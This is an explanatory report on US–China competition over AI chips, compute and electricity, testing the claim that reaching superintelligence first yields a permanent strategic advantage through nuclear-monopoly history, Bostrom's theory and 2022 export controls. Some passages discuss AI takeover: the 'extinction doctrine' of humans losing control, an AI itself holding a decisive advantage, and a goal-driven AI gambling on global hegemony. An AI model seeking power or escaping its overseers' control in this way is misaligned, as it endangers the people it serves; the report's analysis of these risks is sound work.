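# US and Chinese competition over AI infrastructure, and whether superintelligence would give a permanent strategic advantage

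## What the claim says and what it depends on

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) and to secure the chips, data centres and electricity it runs on. In late 2026 the US government was negotiating with China about AI while narrowing China's access to chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, over the objections of China's foreign and commerce ministries, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and a meeting between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen three days later brought no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Svab (2026), in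 *Is America Winning The AI Race?*, asked ten defence and cybersecurity experts who was ahead. Most thought the United States led in the best models, computing power and chip quality, while China had the manufacturing capacity to put AI into products quickly. Seven American technology companies are on track to spend more than $700 billion on AI in 2026, which is more than any country's military budget except that of the United States, according to The Jakarta Post's *Super Intelligence, anarchy, and the next Cold War* (2026).

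Commercial profit is one reason to spend so much on AI infrastructure and try so hard to hold a rival back. Another is a belief about how the contest ends. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told an interviewer, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". Svab quotes this line but notes that most of his experts found it too apocalyptic. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Remarks like these shorten a long argument, which is roughly that the first state to build AI far beyond human ability could gain an advantage large enough to dominate the world, and could then keep that advantage for good. This report calls this the permanent advantage claim. It might be true, but it contains several different assertions, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

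### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. The gap between them could be very large. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that superintelligence might be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above frogs or fieldmice. They also define AGI a little more strictly, comparing it with the most competent humans. Small differences like this matter in debates about whether AGI already exists, as a few researchers think it does.

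Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, if it does. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI even odds of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they add that expected timelines have shortened quickly since. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* says superintelligence could come within three to five years if "scaling laws" continue to hold. These are observed patterns in which models improve predictably as developers increase model size, data and computing power. Many leaders of AI companies expect them to hold. Segal himself considers superintelligence possible but by no means certain.

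Scaling laws also connect a theory about superintelligence to competition over power stations. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. The finished model then uses compute again whenever someone runs it. A country with more compute can therefore train larger models and run more copies of them. AI infrastructure is everything that supplies compute: chips, memory, data centres, networks and electricity. A shortage of any one of these can leave the others idle. For example, a data centre full of chips can't operate without a grid connection. Firms can also rent compute in someone else's data centre instead of owning chips, which is why a rule about remote access matters.

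A frontier model is a model at or near the highest general capability of its time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and the developer cannot recall copies once people have them. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, and it doesn't require access to the other model's weights. Svab's article attributes part of the efficiency of Chinese models to distillation. Open weights and distillation both let a country that is behind benefit from the leader's work without paying for all of it again.

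### Two meanings of "super intelligence"

Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general, which is much broader than the technical concept. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the country should drop the term "artificial intelligence" because the first word makes the technology "sound fake", as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications.

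The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, renames artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" but keeps the existing statutory definition. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, that definition covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Software that recommends films seems to qualify. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), Trump said in late November that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would soon make the term mandatory, though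 neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details.

The term "super intelligence" already had a scientific meaning. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out that scientists use it for AI that beats humans at every conceivable task, and judges today's frontier models to be nowhere near that level. A reader who took an American official's "lead in super intelligence" in the scientific sense would wrongly conclude that the race was over. The same ambiguity affects diplomacy. After the September summit in Washington, the White House announced that both leaders had agreed on the new term, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry says it "respects" the change, as quoted in The Jakarta Post, but has signalled no plans to adopt it. The planned US–China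 dialogue on super intelligence, described in VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), concerns the testing of advanced models before release, human control over them, and a channel for reporting serious incidents, all of which apply to existing AI as much as to anything superhuman.

From here on, "superintelligence" as one word has only the technical meaning. "Super Intelligence" as two words appears only in official names and quotations.

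### Being first, being decisive, being permanent

Being first means reaching a capability before anyone else. A decisive strategic advantage, a phrase the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in 2014, is a lead in power over others large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". A permanent advantage requires still more, because a state could hold a decisive advantage for a year, decline to use it, and lose it.

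The first of these may not lead to the third, though people easily assume it does. A state that reached superintelligence three weeks before its rival might gain very little from being first. Mateusz argues in an essay written at Convergence Analysis, a research group, that even a great superiority in power may not be decisive. The United States was stronger by every measure than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but did not secure the political outcomes it wanted. Mateusz also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have violently resisted attempts at contact. No industrial state has brought them into modern civilisation.

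The island is a weak example, since outsiders have almost nothing to gain there, as Mateusz largely concedes. The wars are better evidence, but they show only that a strong state may be unable to govern a weaker society without sacrifices it is unwilling to make. A state that wanted permanent dominance through AI might only need to stop its rivals' AI programmes and keep them stopped, without governing anyone. That is a smaller task than running Afghanistan, although the rival in question has nuclear weapons and Afghanistan did not. The claim therefore depends a good deal on what "decisive" has to include. Mateusz's standard is imposing one's values on other countries without causing morally unacceptable harm, but a state with fewer scruples or narrower aims would face a lower one.

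### Calendar leads and capability leads

There are also two ways to measure how far ahead the leader is. The calendar lead is how much later the follower reaches the same capability. If a Chinese model matches in June what an American model could do the previous December, the calendar lead is six months. The capability lead is how much more the leader's systems can do than the follower's at a given moment. This is the lead that would matter in a conflict, but it is harder to measure because it requires a scale for comparing the systems.

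The faster progress is, the larger the capability gap that a given lead in time produces. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every six months, and the follower reaches each level six months after the leader. The leader's systems then score twice as high as the follower's. If the doubling time falls to one month and stays there for half a year, the follower is still six months behind at the end of that period, but the leader's score has doubled six times, so its systems score 2⁶, or 64, times as high as the follower's.

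Advocates of racing have this mechanism in mind when they talk about an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress caused by AI systems improving AI systems. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who thinks it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in such an explosion. He thinks the leader might go from roughly human-level systems to substantially superhuman ones in that time.

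However, the follower in the example reaches the same level six months later. If progress then slows, because chips or electricity run short or the easier improvements are used up, the 64-fold gap closes without the follower doing anything clever. The leader's temporary advantage can become permanent only if the leader acts before the gap closes, progress keeps accelerating, or the follower fails to reach the same level.

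### The five links

Put together, the permanent advantage claim needs five things to be true:

1. One state reaches superintelligence first.
2. Its capability lead over every rival becomes large.
3. That lead converts into military or economic superiority.
4. Rivals cannot copy, match or sabotage it in time.
5. The leader keeps control of its own systems and stops later catch-up.

The first may not hold even though somebody has to be first, because two countries might arrive so close together that the order hardly matters, or the winner might be a company. Segal observes that private laboratories hold most of the ability to develop frontier models and most of the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses. For a state to be first, its government must be able to direct what such a laboratory has built.

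The second link usually rests on the automation of AI research. Amadori and colleagues describe what they call the "dominance doctrine", which holds that once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, human researchers no longer limit the pace, each gain speeds up the next, and the gap between the leader and everyone else can only widen. Mateusz replies that nobody knows what conditions this process requires or where it stops. Even if the process occurs, the gap need not keep widening. It widens only while the leader improves faster than the follower, and a follower that automates its own research a few months later will also accelerate.

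On the third link, the proposed routes to superiority include cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, coordinated drone swarms, missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, and automated industry that multiplies production. These are conjectures about unbuilt weapons. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligent opponent. They also report the more general objection that even brilliant designs have to be procured and produced. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why the race argument assumes that model capability is decisive and gives little attention to factories, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics. An advocate can answer that a sufficiently capable AI would help build the factories. That may be right, but construction takes time, and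 the leader may have only a few months.

The fourth link depends on whether the leader has enough time to exploit its lead. A rival that has fallen behind can still prevent this by stealing the weights, reaching the same capability on its own, or damaging the leader's project first. Some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Mateusz raises the possibility that China might attack first if it expected the United States to be close to a decisive system.

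The fifth link requires the leader to keep control of systems far more capable than the people in charge of them. Amadori and colleagues identify confidence that this is possible as the main difference between the dominance doctrine and what they call the "extinction doctrine". Believers in the extinction doctrine largely agree about how quickly AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they expect humans to lose control of it, in which case the first state to build superintelligence wins nothing. The leader must also prevent everyone else from ever building a superintelligence, by threat or by force if they do not agree to stop. Amadori and colleagues add that the victorious state might not remain internally stable.

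Any one of these links can fail even if the earlier ones hold. A state could reach superintelligence first and find that its lead is small. It could have a huge lead in software but no time to turn it into weapons. It could disarm its rivals and then lose control of the AI that did it. Because the claim depends on all five links, it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. If each link had an 80% chance of holding when the earlier ones hold (an invented figure, for illustration only), the chance of all five holding would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

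That calculation is not an estimate. The links affect one another, so each probability has to assume that the earlier links have held. An immense capability lead would make military superiority more likely and sabotage harder, so someone convinced of the second link has reason to assign higher probabilities to the third and fourth. Such a lead might also make the fifth less likely, since the systems that overwhelm a rival most easily may be the hardest for their owners to control. Assigning each link a pessimistic probability in isolation and multiplying the results will give an answer that is too low.

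Even if all five links hold, they do not settle whether a country should race. Mateusz distinguishes the claim that the United States can obtain a decisive advantage through AI from the claims that having one would be good for the United States and that trying to get one remains its best option once other countries have reacted. Much of the practical disagreement is about the last claim. An American project aimed at dominance could provoke a Chinese project with the same aim that would not otherwise have existed, and both countries might then cut corners on safety to finish first. However, the case for racing does not require the advantage to be permanent. Advocates can argue that even a few years of decisive advantage for a hostile government would be bad enough to justify a large effort to prevent it.

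## 1945 to 2016: the nuclear monopoly and the first theory of a decisive lead

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949. This is the closest modern history has come to testing whether a technological lead can give a permanent strategic advantage. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the development of the atomic bomb*, treats the bomb as a precedent for technologies such as AI, partly because scientists in many countries knew in advance how much it might matter and set out to build it. The American monopoly did not lead to world domination, though it is harder to say whether it could have.

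### What the monopoly was worth

For most of those years the arsenal was tiny. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) lists 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives 6, 11, 32, 110 and 235 for the same years. Some of the difference may come from counting at different times of year, since the 13 for 1947 matches a count at the end of June. Both series more than double between 1948 and 1949. Little more than a month after Hiroshima, the Army Air Forces had asked for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466.

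The United States was also poorly equipped to use the bombs. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) calls American atomic capability before 1950 largely a paper tiger. In 1947 Strategic Air Command, the force responsible for delivering the bombs, had only 22 aircraft that could carry one, and a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, held the bombs. Target information was often wrong or years old. Broiler, a war plan from that year, required 34 bombs for 24 Soviet cities, including seven for Moscow. The planners had little access to the real stockpile figures and assumed at least 100 bombs, about twice what existed in June 1948. Crews would have had to fly one-way missions to some targets. Secrecy also kept Congress ignorant. Senator Brien McMahon, principal author of the law that created the commission, complained in a 1949 speech that only a few officials knew whether the country had five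 bombs or five hundred (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

Even a successful attack might not have won a war. In 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, released a study of atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attacks would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might unite the population and strengthen its will to fight (Gentile, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, 2000). Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have marched west. Battle counts 175 Soviet and 75 Eastern European divisions in 1948, against fewer than 20 American and European ones.

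The monopoly may still have deterred a Soviet attack, as the Air Force secretary, Stuart Symington, claimed in 1948. But he was arguing for a bigger Air Force budget, and a National Security Council paper that year judged that Moscow wasn't seeking a war anyway. The bomb did little to get the Soviet Union to do what Washington wanted. In September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister that he would "pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket" if the stalling continued. The Soviet Union went on tightening its hold on Eastern Europe, and in 1948 it blockaded West Berlin.

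### The Baruch Plan

The United States could also have traded its monopoly for an agreement. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war in 1945, thought the supposed secrets of the bomb were scientific facts that other countries would eventually discover for themselves. A government committee proposed international control of atomic energy in March 1946, and the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or controlled the world's atomic resources, including the American arsenal.

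The United States would surrender its bombs only after inspection was working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before it accepted inspection. Soviet leaders feared that the plan would preserve the American monopoly, and in December 1946 they declined to endorse it. Their fear was reasonable, because the Soviet Union would have given up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. If the arrangement had then collapsed, the Americans would have been further ahead than before. Anyone who offers to share control of a technology while still ahead in it faces this difficulty, even if the offer is sincere.

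### Preventive war, and how the monopoly ended

Some American officers wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. Gentile traces their case to the belief that no defence could stop every bomber, and that the safest course was therefore to destroy the enemy's air force and factories before it attacked. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the Bikini atomic tests recommended that the United States revise its traditional idea of aggression so that its forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider the change, and bracketed the relevant paragraphs for him because they regarded the decision as political.

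Truman rejected preventive war, writing later that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". Gentile gives two reasons why it never became official policy. Americans believed strongly in not throwing the first punch, and nobody could say what would justify one, such as whether hostile Soviet rhetoric or a Soviet bomb would be enough. The shortage of bombs and aircraft gave Truman another reason for caution, although the moral objection would have remained with a larger arsenal.

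He had warning that the opportunity was temporary. Lieutenant General Albert Wedemeyer told the National War College in January 1947 that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years. Two of the most public calls for preventive war came in 1950, when it already had them. In August, the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards, General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force relieved him of his post.

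Espionage helped end the monopoly. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, and David Greenglass, a machinist there, passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union, whose first device closely followed the American plutonium design. The information saved Soviet scientists time and false starts, but they still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. They would probably have succeeded without any help, but later. Someone who stole an AI model's weights would get more than the Soviet Union got from Fuchs, because the weights are the finished product.

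### Good's intelligence explosion

The bomb gave the United States a head start, but it did not make Americans much faster at inventing the next weapon. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described a technology that could speed up the invention of its own successors. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than humans can, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

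The argument shows that there would be a feedback loop, but not how fast it would run. Suppose the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which never exceeds two years however many redesigns there are. If instead each improvement is harder to find than the last, and the designer's greater intelligence only just makes up for the difficulty, every redesign takes a year and progress never speeds up.

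Katja Grace raised a related doubt in *Superintelligence 7*, part of a 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book. She observed that people can invest money to get more money, yet financial returns grow steadily, and asked why intelligence should be expected to grow abruptly. One participant replied that an intelligence improving its own design would be a new kind of investment, and that modern economic growth would look explosive to someone from a premodern society. The reply shows that growth rates can jump, but not that they would jump far or soon enough to give one country a lead that others couldn't close.

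### Bostrom's theory

Good's paper was about how machines might affect the pace of invention. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) asked what would happen if several projects were trying to build such machines at once. One of them might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined in terms of "technological and other advantages", so it need not be purely technical. The holder could be a state, a company, or the AI itself.

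Someone with a decisive advantage might use it to form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or a superintelligent AI, and it might govern closely or do little except prevent certain things from happening. An authority like the one in the Baruch Plan would have been a step towards a singleton if it had worked and had the power to enforce its rules. In Bostrom's theory, forming a singleton makes a temporary lead permanent, because a singleton can stop any challenger while the challenger is still weak.

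Whether one project gets that far depends largely on the takeoff, which is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. At first most of the effort comes from people. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, most of it comes from the system itself, so the effort increases as the system improves. If recalcitrance does not rise equally fast, progress accelerates. Grace noticed that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar pace. If so, a leader would pull away only late in the process.

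### Takeoff time against the usual lag

Bostrom distinguishes fast, moderate and slow takeoffs. How much the speed matters for rivalry depends on how far the next project is behind the leader, for example six months (a made-up figure for illustration).

In a fast takeoff lasting a week, the leader has a superintelligence about 25 weeks before the follower's takeoff begins. Two projects are unlikely to be in takeoff at the same time, and Bostrom expects the first project to gain a decisive advantage.

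In a moderate takeoff lasting a year, the follower is halfway through when the leader finishes, and the leader may or may not gain a decisive lead. If most of the improvement came in the last few weeks, the follower would still be far weaker at its halfway point. But it would know by then that success was possible, and might have learned or stolen something about how to achieve it.

In a slow takeoff of 20 years, the follower is still six months from finishing when the leader finishes. By then many other states and companies would probably have joined in, and governments would have had years to react. Bostrom thinks a single winner is much less likely in this case, though not everyone agrees that a fast takeoff is necessary. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2016 essay by Kaj Sotala on how an AI might gain a decisive advantage without one.

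To judge what lag to expect, Bostrom compiled a table of past races in strategically important technologies, such as nuclear weapons and rockets, showing when the first state succeeded and when others followed. For the atomic bomb, the lag was a little over four years, far longer than a takeoff of a few weeks. The table shows that a second state usually succeeds too, but its lags may be a poor guide to AI. Those technologies needed large new industrial plants, whereas an AI follower that already had enough chips could use a new training method as soon as it learned of it. A leader can also lengthen the lag by keeping its methods secret or denying the follower equipment.

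A lead must also last long enough for its holder to turn the capability into control over rivals. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on possible routes to domination, discusses how long someone would need to hold a superintelligence to do this, and whether a few hours would be enough for a rogue employee or a few days for a military coup. The United States in 1945 needed years. It already had the technology, but it did not have the stock of bombs and bombers that Broiler required until towards the end of the monopoly, if then. Its four-year lead in the technology was therefore a much shorter lead in usable weapons, and a superintelligence that had to rely on factories would lose some of its lead in the same way.

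### Does the nuclear case count for or against?

Participants in Grace's reading group disagreed about whether the United States could have used its nuclear monopoly to dominate the world in 1945. Joshua Fox suggested that it could have, by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and replacing its bombs quickly while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another participant answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so it would more likely have responded to losing a few cities by sending its army across the rest of Europe. The second view fits the evidence better, because Fox's plan required replacing the bombs quickly and the United States had only nine in 1946, by the Energy Department's count.

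Fox offered the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as a better example of a decisive lead because in each, a few hundred men defeated an empire of millions. Others objected that the Spaniards depended on epidemics and many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could recruit human allies too. That is a fair answer, but it means superior technology only partly explains the conquests.

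The leader's size also matters. The group discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, pointed out that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of total output. One objection was that a project need not outproduce everyone if it can defeat the world's main armies or steal faster than the economy grows. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would confiscate a rich company's assets than that the company would rob the world without serious repercussions. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone, but otherwise saw little reason to consider AI exceptional.

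These numbers are much less discouraging for a state. A country with a quarter of the world economy would have to triple its output to match all the others combined, if none of them grew. But the United States emerged from the war as the leading power, with Europe in ruins and the Soviet Union rebuilding, and even with the bomb it could not dictate terms to the Soviets.

The later Cold War gives little support to the idea that technical leads last. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) describes later advances, including the hydrogen bomb, smaller warheads and more accurate missiles. The Soviet Union eventually matched each of them, and the United States could neither sustain its superiority nor exploit it. The technology analyst Dan Wang applies the same lesson to AI in a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* He argues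 that unless the advantage is decisive immediately, Chinese laboratories will probably follow closely, and the United States may fail to keep a monopoly on superintelligence, as it did with the bomb. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy article, points out that coming first did matter in the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Germany or Japan had built the bomb first. The value of an early lead therefore depends on whether the country that holds it is already at war.

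Bostrom replies that human restraint may explain much of the nuclear precedent. People who hold a decisive advantage may not want unlimited power, or may follow moral rules that forbid seizing it. They may also be unsure of winning, fail to agree among themselves, or find the drawbacks too great. A superintelligent AI pursuing its own goals might have few of these inhibitions. One member of the reading group gave the example of a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of global hegemony and a 50 per cent chance of destruction. The United States would probably have refused it, but an AI with no aversion to risk and no moral rules might accept.

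This is a good reason to fear an AI that acts for itself, but it applies less to an AI that obeys a government. Somebody in Truman's position would still decide whether to attack, with much the same scruples and similarly divided advisers. A superintelligence could predict reliably whether an attack would work, or find a way to disable weapons without killing many people. Truman had no such help, and a president who did might decide differently. But China, unlike the Soviet Union in 1947, has nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

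## 2017 to January 2025: AI and chips become strategic technology

China and the United States both decided that AI mattered to national power without needing a theory of superintelligence. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The State Council called AI a "strategic technology that will lead in the future" and wanted China to build a first-mover advantage in it. It argued that developed countries were already making AI a national strategy, so China had to take the initiative.

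The plan calls for China to catch up with the world's advanced level by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The State Council also set targets for the size of the core AI industry: more than 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. Meeting them would take growth of about 21 per cent a year over the decade. Governments often plan for promising industries in this way. The State Council probably did not expect Good's intelligence explosion by 2030, since an output target for that year would then have been of little use.

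*From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) notes that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government's plan set targets. The State Council left most commercial choices to companies, but it wanted civilian and military researchers to share their results and resources. It also acknowledged China's weaknesses in basic theory, talent, key equipment and high-end chips.

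### From two generations ahead to as far ahead as possible

The US Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in a 2018 defence act. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission. Its final report, in March 2021, told Congress that "we must win the AI competition" (The Washington Times, 2021). The commission wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025 (Defense One, *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds*, 2021). It also proposed $40 billion of federal spending as a "modest down payment" and wanted the country to stay two generations ahead of China in chip manufacturing (VentureBeat, *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*). But it opposed a general technological separation from China, which it thought could deprive American universities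 and companies of scarce talent (South China Morning Post, *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*).

Bob Work, Schmidt's deputy on the commission, said the United States was two generations ahead in advanced hardware but "110 miles away" from being two generations behind, according to remarks reproduced by the consulting firm WestExec. That is roughly the width of the strait between China and Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips.

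On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

This was a large change, because a country that wants to stay two generations ahead can sell its rival better chips whenever its own improve, while one that wants the largest possible lead has a reason to stop the rival from progressing at all. Sullivan's model was the sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced it to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. He wanted to use export controls to harm adversaries as well as to keep technology from them. He did not mention superintelligence or claim that a lead could be permanent.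 He grouped AI with microelectronics and quantum computing, and considered biotechnology and clean energy just as important.

Biden had signed the CHIPS and Science Act a month earlier. It put $52 billion into American chip manufacturing and research, which Sullivan said was more than the Manhattan Project cost, adjusted for inflation. Companies that took the money accepted limits on investing in China. The act addressed the weakness Work had described, but slowly, because chip factories take years to build.

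### Why chips are the point of control

A government that wants to slow a rival's AI could try to withhold ideas, data, skilled people or chips. Researchers publish ideas, anyone can copy data, and people can move abroad or teach others. Chips are easier to withhold because they are physical objects. Two companies can't use the same chip at once, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them.

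Very few companies can make these chips, and none does so alone. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, told NPR (2024) that Nvidia designs the most popular AI chips, companies such as TSMC in Taiwan manufacture them, and other companies supply the factory equipment.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
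| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Mentor Graphics | United States (Siemens of Germany owns Mentor) |
| Lithography, which prints circuit patterns on silicon | ASML; Nikon and Canon for older processes | Netherlands; Japan |
| Other manufacturing equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA; Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan |
| Fabrication | TSMC; Samsung | Taiwan; South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |

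American, Japanese and Dutch companies account for nearly 90 per cent of global sales of advanced chipmaking equipment, according to CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*. If their three governments agree, they can therefore cut off most of the equipment a new chip factory needs.

### The October 2022 controls

On 7 October 2022, three weeks after Sullivan's speech, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, said that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its citizens. It also cited China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Exporters could still apply for licences, but officials would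 refuse them by default.

Earlier controls had mostly targeted particular organisations. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology. The university obtained them through shell companies and kept building supercomputers with them, as Allen recounts in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" makes it hard to sell to Chinese companies without also supplying the army. The Biden administration gave up trying to separate civilian and military buyers. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* calls this a reversal of more than 25 years of American trade and technology policy.

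The controls apply at four points in the supply chain. When Nvidia and AMD disclosed the first restrictions that September, critics noticed that if a ban on chip sales forced Nvidia out of China, its revenue there would go to Chinese chip designers, who could use it to catch up. Nvidia had an estimated 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China, partly because so much software depends on its programming system, CUDA. CSIS accepts this reasoning for a ban on chip sales alone, but argues that the other three restrictions address the problem. They keep Chinese designers from using American design software and foreign factories, keep Chinese factories from buying advanced American equipment, and keep Chinese equipment makers from buying American components.

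The restrictions on factories depended on the type of chip they made. For logic chips, which do the calculating, they began at roughly the 16- or 14-nanometre generation, where a smaller number means a more advanced process. The thresholds were 18 nanometres for working memory and 128 layers for storage memory. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had only reached mass production at 14 nanometres that year, eight years after Intel. A factory already working at these levels could not buy even older American equipment for that work. Americans also needed a licence to service its machines, which often need the supplier's engineers on site.

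### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

Most of the chips that Washington wanted to keep from China never pass through the United States. The foreign direct product rule deals with this by extending American law to some goods made abroad. In the version that the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote for advanced computing in 2022, a foreign-made chip needs an American licence if three things are true:

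1. The chip meets the performance thresholds.
2. It is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or it comes from a plant in which a major component is such a product.
3. The seller knows that the chip, or something containing it, is going to China.

Suppose a company in Beijing designs an AI chip above the thresholds and orders it from TSMC. TSMC would need an American licence because its plant depends on American machines, even though neither company is American and the chip would travel from Taiwan to China. Washington would almost certainly refuse the licence. TSMC has good reason to comply, since it could otherwise lose access to American equipment. CSIS says that the rule prevents 28 Chinese organisations, including supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek, from having any type of chip made abroad.

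The rule depends on the seller using American technology that it can't easily replace. It would have been much less useful if Dutch and Japanese suppliers had taken over the equipment sales that American companies lost. The Netherlands and Japan announced their own equipment controls in March 2023.

### One chip and two sets of thresholds

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it met two conditions. It had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 on this measure:

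processing score = bits per operation × trillions of operations per second

Multiplying by the number of bits makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable. A chip scores 4,800 if it does 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The condition on data exchange was there because large models are trained across many chips that must constantly pass results to one another. Chips for games consoles work mostly alone, so the condition excluded them.

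Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for training AI in 2022, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its score is 16 × 312 = 4,992, and it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence. Nvidia then produced the A800 for China, which was the same chip with its data exchange cut to 400 gigabytes a second. Because the A800 met only one of the two conditions for requiring a licence, Nvidia could sell it without one. The H800 scored more than three times the threshold, but its slower connections made it legal too. For about a year Chinese companies could buy chips that calculated as fast as the American versions, though they had to do some extra work to get around the slower connections.

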